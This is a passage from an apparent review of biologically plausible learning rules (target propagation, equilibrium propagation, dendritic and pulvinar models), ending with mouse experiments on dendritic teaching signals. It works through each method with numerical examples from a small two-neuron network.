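| Feedback alignment | 1.85 | 41.97 | 37.44 | 93.08 |
| Difference target propagation | 1.83 | 42.32 | 39.47 | 98.34 |
| Simplified version, no gradients | 2.28 | 54.27 | 45.66 | 99.28 |
| Simplified version with extra outputs | 1.86 | 45.40 | 40.21 | not tested |

On ImageNet, difference target propagation did little better than random guessing, which would be wrong 99.9% of the time because there are 1,000 categories. Backpropagation clearly learned, although it also did badly by its usual standards, and a convolutional network trained with it got 63.93% wrong.

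The simplified version seems to have failed because its targets contained too little information. Every picture of a horse has the same correct output, so the top hidden layer gets little guidance specific to each picture. The extra outputs in the last row, which were random functions of the hidden activity, gave the inverse more information and recovered much of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Bartunov and colleagues thought it was too early to conclude that target propagation could not work on ImageNet, because engineers had spent years tuning architectures for backpropagation and almost no time tuning them for its rivals. That caution still applies. In August 2026, Al Mubasher and Awad listed target propagation as performing well below backpropagation at ImageNet scale, but their evidence was Bartunov and colleagues' 2018 test.

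### Targets that carry gradients

The largest improvement came when Ernoult, Normandin and colleagues (2022) stopped training the feedback weights to approximate an inverse of the forward mapping. Their paper, *Towards Scaling Difference Target Propagation by Learning Backprop Targets*, kept the equations for computing targets.

Like weight mirrors, their method relies on random jitter. If the hidden neuron in the small network jitters by ξ, the feedback synapse returns V × 0.8 × ξ. Ordinary target propagation trains V to make the returned jitter equal to ξ, which gives V = 1.25. Ernoult and colleagues reward V for returning a jitter that goes in the same direction as ξ, and penalize it for amplifying separate noise in the output. If both noises have the same variance, the average quantity to minimize is proportional to

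½ × V² − 0.8 × V

which is smallest at V = 0.8. The feedback weight has learned w2 itself. The hidden target becomes 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.98, and the hidden error is backpropagation's 0.48.

On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network trained this way classified 85.3% of test images correctly, compared with 86.3% for backpropagation and 76.3% for the best version of Meulemans and colleagues' Gauss-Newton method. A six-layer network reached 89.4%, compared with 89.1% for backpropagation. On ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the first guess was correct for 36.8% of images in a single run, compared with 37.5% for backpropagation.

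These results are very good, but they are not evidence for inversion, because the feedback weights end up matching the forward ones and the target is just the activity plus the backpropagated error. Ernoult and colleagues say that Gauss-Newton targets move the activities efficiently but seem to be a poor choice for lowering the loss. Their finding supports the view that useful feedback weights are approximate copies of the forward weights, which brains would still have to learn.

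Castiglione, Buckley and Simpson (2026), in *Trust Your Targets*, defend the Gauss-Newton interpretation. They point out that earlier proofs assumed a single example at a time, so a layer could always hit its target exactly. With many examples, the targets conflict, and the layer has to miss some. The usual local loss counts misses of the same size equally, even though a miss of 0.1 in a hidden neuron changes the output by 0.08 if its outgoing weight is 0.8, but by only 0.01 if the weight is 0.1. Castiglione and colleagues weight each miss by its effect on the output, and solve each layer's problem nearly completely instead of taking one small step.

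On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the new method reached 13% error in about 7 updates, while backpropagation with Adam, a standard optimizer, needed about 25,700. But each of the new method's updates takes up to 201 backward passes, so the fair comparison is about 1,300 passes against 25,700. K-FAC, an established method that also uses curvature, needed 2,700. On MNIST, K-FAC needed the fewest passes of the three, 467 against 738 for the new method. These counts somewhat favor the new method, because it works best with larger batches, which take more computation per pass. Its final accuracy was about the same as the others'.

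This optimizer is promising, but it doesn't help answer the biological objection, because each update starts with a backward pass that computes the exact J, which contains the forward weights. The experiments are also limited to small networks on the two easiest datasets.

*Forward Target Propagation* (2025) uses only forward passes, which avoids learned feedback weights, and performed nearly as well as backpropagation in networks of up to six layers. Target propagation has no comparable result on full-size ImageNet. The closest recent result comes from a related method. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) reports a 34.7% error for a ten-layer network, slightly worse than backpropagation.

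### Driving the output to its target

A network can find an inverse by trial and correction while it runs, instead of storing one in its feedback weights. In *Credit Assignment in Neural Networks through Deep Feedback Control*, Meulemans, Tristany Farinha and colleagues (2021) add a controller that compares the output with its target, accumulates the difference, and adjusts every neuron's activity through feedback connections until the output reaches the target. Each synapse then changes in proportion to its input times the gap between the neuron's actual activity and the activity its forward inputs alone would produce.

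In the small network, the controller sends a signal u to the hidden neuron with weight 0.8 and to the output neuron with weight 1. Raising u by 1 raises the output by 0.8 × 0.8 + 1 = 1.64, so u settles at 0.6 / 1.64 = 0.366. The controller then pushes the hidden neuron by 0.293 and the output neuron by 0.366. These pushes equal the errors in the settled predictive-coding network, so the weight changes are also the same, about 0.029 each. The controller reaches the same state without error neurons in the hidden layer.

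The feedback weights don't have to match the forward ones. If the feedback weight to the hidden neuron is −0.3 instead of 0.8, u settles at 0.6 / 0.76 = 0.789, which pushes the hidden neuron by −0.237, in the wrong direction. The output neuron's push of 0.789 more than compensates, and together the pushes bring the output to its target. Weight changes that reproduce the pushes therefore lower the loss. Meulemans and colleagues prove this for arbitrary feedback weights, provided that the steps are small, the learning rates suit the size of each layer's input, and the network settles.

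The last condition partly replaces the weight matching that backpropagation requires. If the feedback weight to the hidden neuron is below −1.25, raising u lowers the output, and the controller keeps pushing harder in the wrong direction. So the feedback's combined effect on the output must be in the right direction, but the feedback to individual neurons can be wrong. Under stricter conditions, including training on one example at a time, the method matches Gauss-Newton optimization of all the weights together. The feedback weights can then take many forms besides copies or inverses of the forward weights.

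The 2021 theory assumed that the output target was very close to the current output. Meulemans, Tristany Farinha and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Control for Credit Assignment with Strong Feedback*, object to tiny feedback signals because brains are noisy and feedback from higher areas noticeably changes neural activity. In their version, the controller pushes the output all the way to the correct answer, and learning reduces the push needed. *The least-control principle for local learning at equilibrium* (2022) extends this idea to any network that settles to a steady state.

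The loss to minimize is half the sum of the squared pushes. In the small network, with feedback weights of 0.8 and 1, this loss is 0.110, the same as the energy of the settled predictive-coding network. It falls to 0.093 after one weight change, and when it reaches zero, the network gives the right answer without any push. Unlike an output error, this loss is spread over the neurons, and each neuron's share depends only on the push it receives. The gradient for each synapse is also local, because it equals minus the synapse's input times the push on the receiving neuron.

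However, the rule follows this gradient exactly only if the controller uses the smallest pushes that work, and finding them requires the right feedback weights. With a feedback weight of 0.3 to the hidden neuron, the controller needs pushes of 0.145 and 0.484, and the total rises to 0.128. With strong feedback, the feedback weights therefore need to keep the pushes small, which is a much weaker requirement than copying the forward weights exactly. The 2022 strong-feedback paper gives rules for learning the forward and feedback weights at the same time, using only signals present at the synapse.

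### How much of the objection remains

Target propagation needs a target for the output, and its theory leaves open where that target comes from. Lee and colleagues list this question among the problems they leave for later.

Learned inverses could help in the intermediate case that Hinton described, where a speaker can hear the right sound but isn't told how to move the tongue. If a baby babbles and learns to reconstruct each movement from the sound it produced, the same inverse can later turn a heard sound into a movement to aim for. This would be target propagation through the vocal tract, with babbling providing the training noise without a teacher.

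The inverses have to change as the forward weights change. One step of learning lowers the correct inverse from 1.25 to about 1.20. Training the inverse uses the same feedback synapses that carry targets, so the two jobs conflict. In the 2018 tests, alternating between them worked much better than doing both at once, with an error of 42% instead of 59% on CIFAR-10 with fully connected layers. Bartunov and colleagues suggest that waking and sleep could provide the alternation, but they knew of no evidence that clearly supported separate forward and backward phases in the brain. Ernoult and colleagues trained both sets of weights together, but this required several feedback updates for each batch of images. They argue that short local loops in cortex might be fast enough to make these updates.

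The difference correction also requires the hidden neuron to subtract V times the actual output from V times the output target. Either the two signals arrive through the same synapses at different times and the neuron remembers the earlier one, or they arrive through separate feedback pathways with matching weights, which would reintroduce the weight transport problem.

Finally, although no gradient travels between layers, the synapse for w1 still needs a signal that reflects the signed difference between the target, 1.25, and the activity, 0.5. In the control-based versions, the neuron's total activity includes the push, so it differs from the activity that the forward input alone would produce. The synapse can learn only if the cell keeps the two separate, for example by registering forward input in one part of the cell and combined activity in another.

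## Errors carried as differences in activity

A neuron can keep its forward-driven activity apart from its activity with feedback by separating the two in time. It first responds without the teaching signal and then with it, and the change in its firing serves as the error, so no neuron has to represent an error.

In the small network, suppose the output neuron has a return connection to the hidden neuron with the same strength as the forward one, 0.8. While the output is 0.4, the hidden neuron receives 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 from it. If something then drives the output to its target of 1, the hidden neuron receives 0.80. The difference, 0.48, is backpropagation's error signal. With a target of 0, the input from the output neuron falls from 0.32 to 0, and the difference of −0.32 is again backpropagation's error signal. All activity in both cases is zero or positive, so no neuron needs a negative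 firing rate.

*Backpropagation and the brain*, a 2020 review by Timothy Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and three co-authors, generalized this idea. Its hypothesis, neural gradient representation by activity differences (NGRAD), is that feedback connections in cortex change the activity of lower-level neurons, and that synapses use these changes as approximate gradients. The hypothesis does not specify how the differences arise. They could be between one neuron's activity at two moments, between two parts of one cell, or between a target and the actual activity, as in target propagation.

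This breadth makes NGRAD hard to refute as a whole, but it would be weakened if feedback left the activity of lower areas unchanged while an animal learns, or changed it in directions unrelated to better performance. It would also be weakened if plasticity depended only on how active the two cells are, and not on how their activity changes. If disrupting a separate population of error neurons stopped learning, that would favour the rival view.

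### From Boltzmann machines to contrastive Hebbian learning

The oldest of these methods is the Boltzmann machine, which Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski published in 1985. Its neurons switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on their weighted inputs, and each connection has the same strength in both directions. The network runs once with the correct answer imposed on its visible neurons and once without it. Each weight then changes according to how often its two neurons are on together in the first run, minus how often they are in the second.

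Contrastive Hebbian learning applies the same subtraction to neurons with steady firing rates:

change in weight = η × (x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻)

Here x and y are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons. The minus sign marks the free phase, in which the network produces its own answer, and the plus sign marks the clamped phase, in which the output is fixed at the target. The first product is Hebb's rule, and the second is Hebb's rule in reverse. If the network's answer was already right, the two products are equal and the weight stays the same, which prevents the runaway growth of plain Hebbian learning.

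In 1996, Randall O'Reilly derived a close relative, GeneRec, from backpropagation. The name is short for generalized recirculation, after a 1988 method by Hinton and James McClelland. The derivation uses the subtraction described earlier. If feedback weights match forward ones, the change in a hidden neuron's input from the layer above equals its error signal.

The loop between the two neurons complicates this, because extra activity in the hidden neuron raises the output, which raises the hidden activity further. Xiaohui Xie and Sebastian Seung showed in 2003 that contrastive Hebbian learning matches backpropagation if the feedback is very weak. Suppose the return connection in the small network has 1% of the forward strength, or 0.008. The hidden activity is 0.5032 in the free phase and 0.5080 in the clamped phase. The difference is 0.0048, which is 1% of 0.48, so w1 needs a learning rate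 100 times that of w2. A layer one step further from the output would need a rate 10,000 times that of w2. The match with backpropagation is exact only as the feedback strength approaches zero, and it is hard to see how a brain would maintain such a range of learning rates.

Strong feedback avoids the extreme learning rates, but a network with loops can have several stable states, and clamping the output may move it from one to another. The two phases then differ for reasons that have little to do with the error. Scellier and Bengio (2016) note in *Equilibrium Propagation* that the quantity contrastive Hebbian learning minimizes can then become negative, and that learning usually deteriorates.

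### A small nudge to the output

Equilibrium propagation, their alternative, pulls the output slightly towards the target instead of fixing it there. The activities first settle where the network's energy is lowest, as in predictive coding. The second phase adds β times the loss to the energy, where β is a small number that sets the strength of the pull. The activities settle again nearby, and the weights change according to the difference between the two states, divided by β.

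The energy from the predictive-coding section, half the sum of the squared mismatches, keeps the numbers comparable with backpropagation's. In the free phase, the small network settles at a hidden activity of 0.5 and an output of 0.4. With β = 0.01, the output settles at 0.4097 and the hidden activity at 0.5047. The hidden neuron has moved by about 0.0047, or 0.47 per unit of β. The exact formula for this network is

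shift in hidden activity = 0.48 × β / (1 + 1.64 × β)

so the shift per unit of β approaches 0.48 as β shrinks.

| Nudge strength β | Shift in hidden activity | Shift divided by β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.412 |
| 0.01 | 0.0047 | 0.472 |
| 0.001 | 0.00048 | 0.479 |

With β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, w1 rises by 0.047 and w2 by 0.030, almost exactly as in backpropagation. If β is very large, the output is effectively clamped at 1 and the hidden activity moves by 0.293, the same shift as in the settled predictive-coding network.

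A second nudge in the opposite direction removes most of the remaining error. With β = −0.01, the hidden activity falls by 0.00488. The difference in hidden activity between the two nudged states, divided by 0.02, is 0.4801. *Dendritic Neural Networks with Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) uses this symmetric version and describes it as particularly useful in deeper networks.

The method works because, at the free equilibrium, all the forces on each neuron cancel. Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022) show in *Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models* that when the nudge begins, the loss supplies the only unbalanced force, so the activities start to move down its gradient. They argue that contrastive Hebbian learning, equilibrium propagation and the versions of predictive coding that approximate backpropagation all rely on this property. The methods differ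 mainly in how they keep the second state close to the first.

Equilibrium propagation also relies on symmetry, meaning that the two neurons respond equally to inputs to each other. A small constant input of 0.01 to the hidden neuron raises the output by 0.008, and the same input to the output neuron raises the hidden activity by 0.008. The hidden neuron's response to a push at the output therefore reflects how strongly it influences the output. The nudge pushes the output with a force of 0.6 × β, so the hidden activity changes by 0.8 times this, or 0.48 × β. An earlier method for networks with loops, which Luis Almeida and Fernando Pineda developed in 1987, computes the same gradient but requires a different kind of computation in its second phase, whereas the neurons in equilibrium propagation do the same thing in both phases.

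### What the proof assumes

Scellier and Bengio's proof requires an energy function, which for ordinary neurons means that each pair has equally strong connections in both directions. It also requires the network to reach a stable equilibrium in each phase while the input and the weights stay fixed. The result is exact only as β approaches zero.

Requiring symmetric connections brings back the weight transport problem. If the return connection in the small network had strength 0.3 instead of 0.8, the shift in hidden activity per unit of β would tend to 0.18, the signal that feedback alignment delivers. Using differences in activity removes the need for error neurons, but the network still needs useful feedback weights. Scellier and Bengio call the symmetry requirement "a troubling issue" and leave open how learning might produce symmetry.

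The choice of energy also affects which network the gradient describes. With the squared-mismatch energy, the hidden neuron's total input includes −0.64 times its own activity, where 0.64 is w2 squared. In a larger network, hidden neurons would have to inhibit one another by amounts that depend on all their outgoing weights. Scellier and Bengio used a simpler energy, based on John Hopfield's networks, in which each neuron leaks and adds up its inputs. But the free state then differs from the result of an ordinary forward pass. With the weights of the small network, activity circulates between the two neurons until the hidden activity is 1.39 and the output is 1.11. The output is now above the target, so w1 should fall, and the nudge does lower the hidden activity. Equilibrium propagation therefore finds the correct gradient for this network with feedback, not for the original feedforward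 network.

Most realistic models of neurons have no energy function, because their electrical dynamics involve amplification and slow recovery. *Equilibrium Propagation and Hamiltonian Inference in the Diffusive Fitzhugh-Nagumo Model* (Kendall, 2026) extends equilibrium propagation to one of the simplest models that can produce a spike. At a steady state, the response of the neurons' voltages to injected current is still symmetric, and a five-layer network of these neurons reached a 2.8% error on MNIST. However, the steady state excludes spikes, and the model neurons are connected by electrical resistors, which, unlike chemical synapses, conduct equally well both ways. *Equilibrium Propagation for Non-Conservative Systems* (2026) addresses the general case of networks with no energy function.

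Settling is slow on ordinary computers. Scellier and Bengio's networks needed 20 steps in the free phase with one hidden layer, 100 with two and 500 with three. The second phase took only 4 to 8 steps, because the activities only had to start moving. Scellier and Bengio also had to give each layer its own learning rate, which the theory does not call for. The test error on MNIST was between 2% and 3%. Later work has applied the method to much harder datasets. Al Mubasher and Awad cite an 11.7% error on CIFAR-10, and the ten-layer ImageNet network mentioned in the previous section was trained this way.

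In a brain, noise might be the more serious obstacle, as it is for the version of predictive coding that relies on tiny errors. With a nudge of 0.01, a hidden neuron that normally fires 50 spikes per second would fire about 5.05 spikes in a tenth of a second instead of 5, and its firing varies by far more than that from moment to moment. A strong nudge produces a larger difference, which in this network still has the right sign but matches backpropagation less closely.

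### Holding on to the first state

The free and nudged activities occur at different times, so the synapse has to retain information about the first until the second occurs. In *Two-State Dynamical Synapses as a Physical Substrate for Equilibrium Propagation*, Liu and Grollier (2026) propose a synapse with two internal states. A short-lived state drifts towards the product of the activities on the two sides of the synapse, and a permanent state stores the weight. During the nudged phase, a global signal opens a gate, and every change in the short-lived state causes a proportional change in the permanent one.

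For w1, the short-lived state settles at 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 in the free phase and rises to 0.5047 in the nudged phase. The permanent weight accumulates the rise of 0.0047 as it happens, so the synapse doesn't have to store the 0.5 and subtract it. This method's test error on MNIST was 2.24%, compared with 2.28% for the standard method that updates continuously during the nudge.

Learning rules with eligibility traces also combine a fading local state with a global signal, but they change the weight in proportion to the trace itself, whereas this method changes it in proportion to the trace's rate of change. The global signal is also simpler than dopamine in a three-factor rule, because it marks the nudged phase without indicating the size or sign of the error. A brain using this method would still need some signal to mark the phase.

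Scellier and Bengio suggest a link to spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If a synapse changes in proportion to its input times the rate of change of the receiving neuron's activity, its changes resemble those in the classic spike-timing experiments. Adding up these changes from the free state to the nudged state gives the equilibrium-propagation update, provided the two directions of each connection change together.

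### Feedback in a separate dendrite

A cortical pyramidal neuron receives most of its sensory input on basal dendrites near the cell body and much of its feedback farther away, on its apical dendrite. The neuron could therefore keep the two signals physically separate without a second pathway for errors.

*Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards, 2017) presents a model based on this anatomy. Each hidden neuron has a basal compartment, an apical compartment and a cell body. Long-lasting rises in voltage in the apical dendrite, called plateau potentials, act as the learning signal. The model computes one plateau at the end of a forward phase, when the network sees only an image, and another at the end of a target phase, when a teaching current drives the output neurons to the right answer. The difference between the plateaus determines how the basal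 synapses change.

If the feedback weight in the small network is 0.3, the apical voltage is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 in the forward phase and 0.30 in the target phase, a difference of 0.18. The model also passes the voltages through a nonlinear function. Random feedback weights were enough for a network of 500 hidden neurons to classify MNIST digits better than a network without a hidden layer.

Guerguiev and colleagues objected to separate error neurons partly because noise can flip the sign of a small error, so the signal becomes less reliable as learning succeeds. Their own method has some of the same problem, since the two plateaus become harder to tell apart as the output approaches the target. The model also needs two phases and a teaching current, and it is unknown whether the brain has such a current.

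In 2018, João Sacramento and colleagues removed the need for separate phases by adding inhibitory neurons that learn to predict and cancel the feedback to the apical dendrite. In the small network, inhibition of 0.32 would cancel the feedback of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, leaving the apical voltage at zero. When the output moves to 1, the feedback rises to 0.80 but the inhibition stays at 0.32, so 0.48 remains in the dendrite. A neuron can then learn while it responds. The inhibition has to be accurate, because any mismatch has the same effect as an error.

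Learning in a deep network also requires the apical signal to reach the next area down without being confused with the neuron's ordinary output. Alexandre Payeur and colleagues proposed in 2021 that neurons send both messages in the same spike train. In their model, a pyramidal neuron's basal input mainly determines the number of events, each a single spike or a rapid burst, and its apical input mainly determines the fraction of events that are bursts. Some synapses weaken during a burst and so mostly transmit the number of events, while others strengthen and respond mainly to bursts.

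The learning rule compares a neuron's burst fraction with its recent average. For example, if 20% of the neuron's events are usually bursts, feedback that raises the fraction to 30% strengthens the synapses that were active, and feedback that lowers it to 10% weakens them. The rule can therefore represent negative errors without negative firing rates. However, it requires a reliable average, and at ten events per second it takes a while to tell whether a neuron's burst fraction is 20% or 30%.

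### Prediction and outcome in the thalamus

Most of these models do not explain where the second state comes from. O'Reilly's explanation needs no teacher, because the brain can predict what will happen next and then observe it. *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) sets out the current version, the temporal derivative model, named for the change in activity over time. One cycle of prediction and observation takes about 200 milliseconds.

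1. **Prediction.** Cells in layer 6 of many higher cortical areas send numerous weak connections to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with the visual and other posterior areas of cortex. Together they produce a pattern of activity there, which is a prediction of what a lower area will do next.
2. **Outcome.** Cells in layer 5 of the lower area send a few very strong connections to the same pulvinar neurons. These cells fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and are otherwise silent. When they burst, they impose the actual activity pattern on the pulvinar.
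3. **Spread.** The pulvinar never subtracts one pattern from the other. It sends whichever pattern is present back to cortex, and two-way connections between cortical areas spread the change from prediction to outcome.
4. **Learning.** Each synapse strengthens if joint activity on its two sides rises between prediction and outcome, and weakens if it falls.

The learning step needs a subtraction at every synapse, and O'Reilly proposes that two enzymes perform it. Calcium entering the synapse activates the protein calmodulin, which drives both CaMKII, an enzyme that promotes strengthening, and DAPK1, which promotes weakening. If CaMKII responds quickly and DAPK1 slowly, CaMKII's level mostly reflects the outcome while DAPK1's still partly reflects the prediction.

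As a simplified example, suppose CaMKII tracks the average signal over the last 100 milliseconds and DAPK1 tracks the average over the last 200. If the signal rises from 25 to 50 halfway through the 200 milliseconds, the averages are 50 and 37.5, and the difference of +12.5 strengthens the synapse. If it falls from 50 to 25, the difference is −12.5 and the synapse weakens. If the signal stays at 25 or 50, the difference is zero. An ordinary Hebbian rule would strengthen the synapse most when the signal stays at 50.

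O'Reilly, Russin and colleagues described a later version of the theory in *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar* (2020). It used a 100-millisecond cycle, with about 75 milliseconds for prediction and 25 for the outcome, though they expected the real timing to be more flexible. They simulated the visual system learning from short films of rotating objects. Without labels, the model grouped the objects by shape in a way that matched human judgments, while two predictive networks trained with backpropagation did not go beyond the visual similarities in the images.

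### Is it the only sufficient account?

O'Reilly requires a theory of learning in the neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain, to approximate an algorithm known to scale to human-level intelligence, run on known circuits, and explain the chemistry at the synapse. He argues that only backpropagation meets the first requirement, calling this an "open-and-shut case", and that the temporal derivative model is the only version of backpropagation that also meets the other two. He describes the conclusion as deliberately provocative.

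The argument from scale relies on the results of large language models, which learn from exact gradients. Under the theory, the brain would have only an approximation, whose quality depends on how well its feedback weights match its forward weights and how fully its activity settles. O'Reilly and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that their model required too much computation to compete with much larger backpropagation networks. They reasonably asked readers to judge it as a theory of the brain rather than an engineering product, but that means its performance cannot show that the approximation scales.

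The theory requires the layer 6 input to the pulvinar to drive cells there, but physiologists usually describe this input as modulatory, meaning that it adjusts how strongly cells respond to other inputs without driving them itself. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that pulvinar neurons in awake animals fire continuously, which the occasional layer 5 bursts cannot explain, but other inputs could be responsible. Two-way connections between areas are common in cortex, but a learning rule that approximates backpropagation also needs the connection strengths in the two directions to correspond, at least in sign.

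The chemistry is the least settled part. O'Reilly's case for it rests on *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, in which Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026) found the predicted pattern of strengthening and weakening in slices of mouse hippocampus. They describe its molecular basis as "yet to be determined". The theory predicts that the two enzymes act at different speeds, but nobody has yet confirmed this. Because the theory meets the third requirement with a proposed mechanism, its claim to be the only sufficient theory is weaker than it would be if physiologists had observed that mechanism.

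Finally, O'Reilly's comparison with rival theories is incomplete. He argues that cortex shows no sign of the strict separation that error neurons would require, and that error neurons cannot account for the positive representations of objects in higher areas. This is a good argument against classical predictive coding, in which only errors travel upward, but it is weaker against Max and colleagues' circuit, which sends values upward too. He also does not compare his theory with burst coding or the cancellation of feedback in apical dendrites, neither of which needs separate error neurons. He treats learning driven by plateau potentials mainly as a fast process for adjusting a network's outputs, alongside the slower learning that his theory describes.

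## Experiments on learning signals in animals

Theorists have proposed that cortex carries error signals in separate neurons, in apical dendrites, or in changes in firing over time. To test any of these proposals, an experimenter must recognize an error signal in a recording, which requires knowing both the loss and how the neuron affects it. In the small network, the hidden neuron's error signal switches from 0.48 to −0.32 when the target changes from 1 to 0. Someone who recorded a positive signal in that neuron without knowing the target or w2 could not tell whether the signal had the right sign.

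In an animal, the loss function and each neuron's effect on it are usually unknown. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences (2026), in *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, quotes the neuroscientist Valerio Francioni, who uses piano practice as an example. Recordings from a student's brain would show neural activity changing as the student improved, but they would not help anyone make the student play better, because nobody knows how single neurons contribute to the performance.

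### A loss written by the experimenters

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this by defining the loss function themselves in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, but the procedure and figures below come from the January 2025 preprint.

A mouse sat under a microscope that measured calcium, which rises in a neuron when it fires. Researchers picked 8 or 10 pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain, and randomly split them into two equal groups, P+ and P−. A computer subtracted the average activity of P− from that of P+ and used the difference to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in P+ turned the stripes towards horizontal, and activity in P− turned them back towards vertical. If the stripes reached horizontal within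 28 seconds, the mouse got a drop of sugar water.

The error was therefore the distance from the target, and the correct direction for each neuron was known. The first section described the same problem with two hidden neurons, whose outgoing weights were 0.8 and −0.8 and which no broadcast signal could tell apart by their average activity. In the mouse experiment, the computer program set the outgoing weights. The two groups of neurons were intermingled in the same patch of cortex and equally active at the start, so the mouse could not succeed just by raising or lowering activity throughout the patch.

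The team set the difficulty so that the activity recorded before training would have succeeded half the time. Six mice averaged a 63% success rate over the first eight days and 80% over the next six. They improved mainly by quieting the P− neurons, while the P+ neurons kept roughly their original activity.

### Opposite signals in the two groups

A layer 5 neuron's cell body and its apical dendrite nearly always light up together, but the relative size of the two responses varies. Earlier work in brain slices had found that the dendritic response is larger when current enters far out on the dendrite and smaller when it enters at the cell body.

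Francioni and colleagues used this to separate the two. For each neuron, they fitted a line that predicted the size of the dendritic response from the size of the response near the cell body, and kept the remainder, which is the actual dendritic response minus the predicted one. If a given cell-body response usually comes with a dendritic response of 8, and on one occasion the dendritic response is 10, the remainder is +2. Anaesthesia, which weakens feedback from higher areas, lowered the remainders, as expected if they reflect input to the dendrite.

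The remainders contained information about the task. A simple classifier that used the remainders of all the neurons in view during the two seconds after a trial was decided could tell rewarded from unrewarded trials with 63% accuracy. When it used the two seconds before, it could tell successes from failures with 57% accuracy. Chance was about 50% for both. These accuracies are low, but well above what the team got after shuffling the labels. The second is more interesting because the reward had not yet arrived.

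The main test compared the two groups when the stripes turned towards the target (error falling) and when they turned away from it (error rising). The table gives the average remainder in standard deviations.

| | P+ dendrites | P− dendrites |
|---|---|---|
| Error falling | 0.005 | −0.14 |
| Error rising | −0.10 | 0.05 |

In all six mice, P+ dendrites responded relatively strongly when the error was falling and P− dendrites when it was rising. A single broadcast signal would have moved both groups the same way. The groups differed by only about 0.15 of a standard deviation in each row, but this was the first direct evidence of a teaching-like signal in cortex that was matched to each neuron's role.

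P+ neurons were more active when the error was falling because their activity reduced it, so a dendrite that merely reflected its own cell body's activity would show the same pattern. The remainders largely address this problem, since they are uncorrelated with the size of the cell body's response. The pattern also held when the team analyzed only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both conditions.

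The same opposite signals also appeared in neurons that had no effect on the stripes but whose activity rose and fell with that of P+ or P− neurons. This result is harder to interpret, because the signal seems to depend as much on a neuron's correlation with P+ or P− neurons as on its actual contribution. The brain may be unable to do better, since it has little information to distinguish a neuron that controls the screen from one that fires alongside it. Correlated fluctuations caused a similar misassignment of credit in node perturbation.

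### Switching off the dendrites

To test whether mice need these signals to learn, the team trained other mice while shining a light that activated a type of inhibitory neuron in layer 1, the outermost layer of cortex. These neurons inhibit the apical dendrites of the pyramidal cells below. Under the light, the difference between P+ and P− dendrites disappeared, and the classifiers could no longer distinguish rewarded trials from unrewarded ones. The mice succeeded in 51% of trials early in training and 56% late, neither reliably better than chance.

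Besides removing a teaching signal, the light cut activity near the cell bodies to about a fifth of its normal rate. The team recalibrated the task with the light on, so the mice started at the same 50% success rate, but an animal has less to learn from when its neurons rarely fire. The light was also on throughout the task, so the experiment cannot separate a failure to learn from a failure to perform.

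An experiment in a different brain area helps with the second problem. *Tuft dendrites in frontal motor cortex enable flexible learning* describes mice that had to relearn a task after its rule switched. Activating the layer 1 neurons that inhibit dendrites impaired relearning but not the behaviour the mice had already learned, as one would expect if they had lost a teaching signal. This result makes it less likely that such inhibition simply incapacitates the animal, at least in that part of the brain.

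### Changes in error, not error

The dendritic signals tracked whether the error was rising or falling, not how large it was, which conflicts with ordinary backpropagation. Suppose the output of the small network goes from 0.4 to 0.5 and back to 0.4, with a target of 1. Backpropagation's error signal for the hidden neuron goes from 0.48 to 0.40 and back to 0.48. It stays positive because raising the hidden neuron's activity would reduce the error at every moment. A signal that tracked changes in the error would be positive as the output rose and negative as it fell. Similarly, backpropagation would have sent P+ neurons a positive signal whenever the stripes were short of horizontal, whichever way they were turning.

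Francioni and colleagues say that their results could also fit difference target propagation, in which learned feedback reconstructs a lower layer's activity from a higher layer's. Feedback that had learned which neurons are usually active when the stripes turn towards horizontal would excite P+ dendrites, and not P− dendrites, every time the stripes turned that way. However, such feedback might be a prediction of each neuron's activity, which an animal could use for purposes other than learning.

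### Teaching or ongoing computation?

Francioni and colleagues also leave open how far the dendritic activity reflects moment-to-moment computation rather than teaching signals for synapses. The experiment did not measure synapses, so the link from dendritic signals to weight changes is inferred from the behaviour and from later changes in activity. The source of the signals is also unknown, and could be higher cortical areas, dopamine or another neuromodulator, or local circuits. The experiment does not show whether errors pass from one area to the next, as they do in backpropagation.

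Apical dendrites probably take part in ongoing computation. According to *Apical amplification*, a 2021 review, the neocortex uses context primarily to amplify selected signals, such as those that mark a figure against its background, as it processes them. In backpropagation, the backward signals only guide learning. The review accepts that input to the apical dendrite also guides learning, but finds no obvious resemblance between this evidence and backpropagation. It adds that an experimenter would have to separate any backpropagated signal from all the other inputs to the same dendrite.

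*Dendritic computation for rule-based flexible categorization* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of a study that *Science* published in October 2026, gives a clear example of a dendritic signal that is not an error. Mice judged sounds as high or low while the boundary between the two moved without warning, so they had to work out the current rule from their rewards (Jiang and Zheng, 2026, in *China Science Daily*). The team imaged layer 5 neurons in the auditory cortex and found that, within a single neuron, the apical dendrite mostly represented the rule the mouse had inferred, while the cell body mostly represented the sound. Inhibiting the dendrites weakened the cell body's signal about the mouse's choice.

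The mouse needs the inferred rule to respond correctly now, whether or not any synapse changes. If layer 5 neurons in the retrosplenial cortex work in a similar way, some of what Francioni and colleagues decoded could be this kind of context. The two findings are compatible, because one dendrite could carry both kinds of signal, and a neuron might even use the same input to respond and to learn. But experimenters can no longer assume that task information in a dendrite is there for teaching. The opposite signs in P+ and P− neurons are better evidence of a teaching signal than the decoding accuracies, because a rule or a reward would not obviously affect the two groups differently.

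### Synapses that respond to a change in rate

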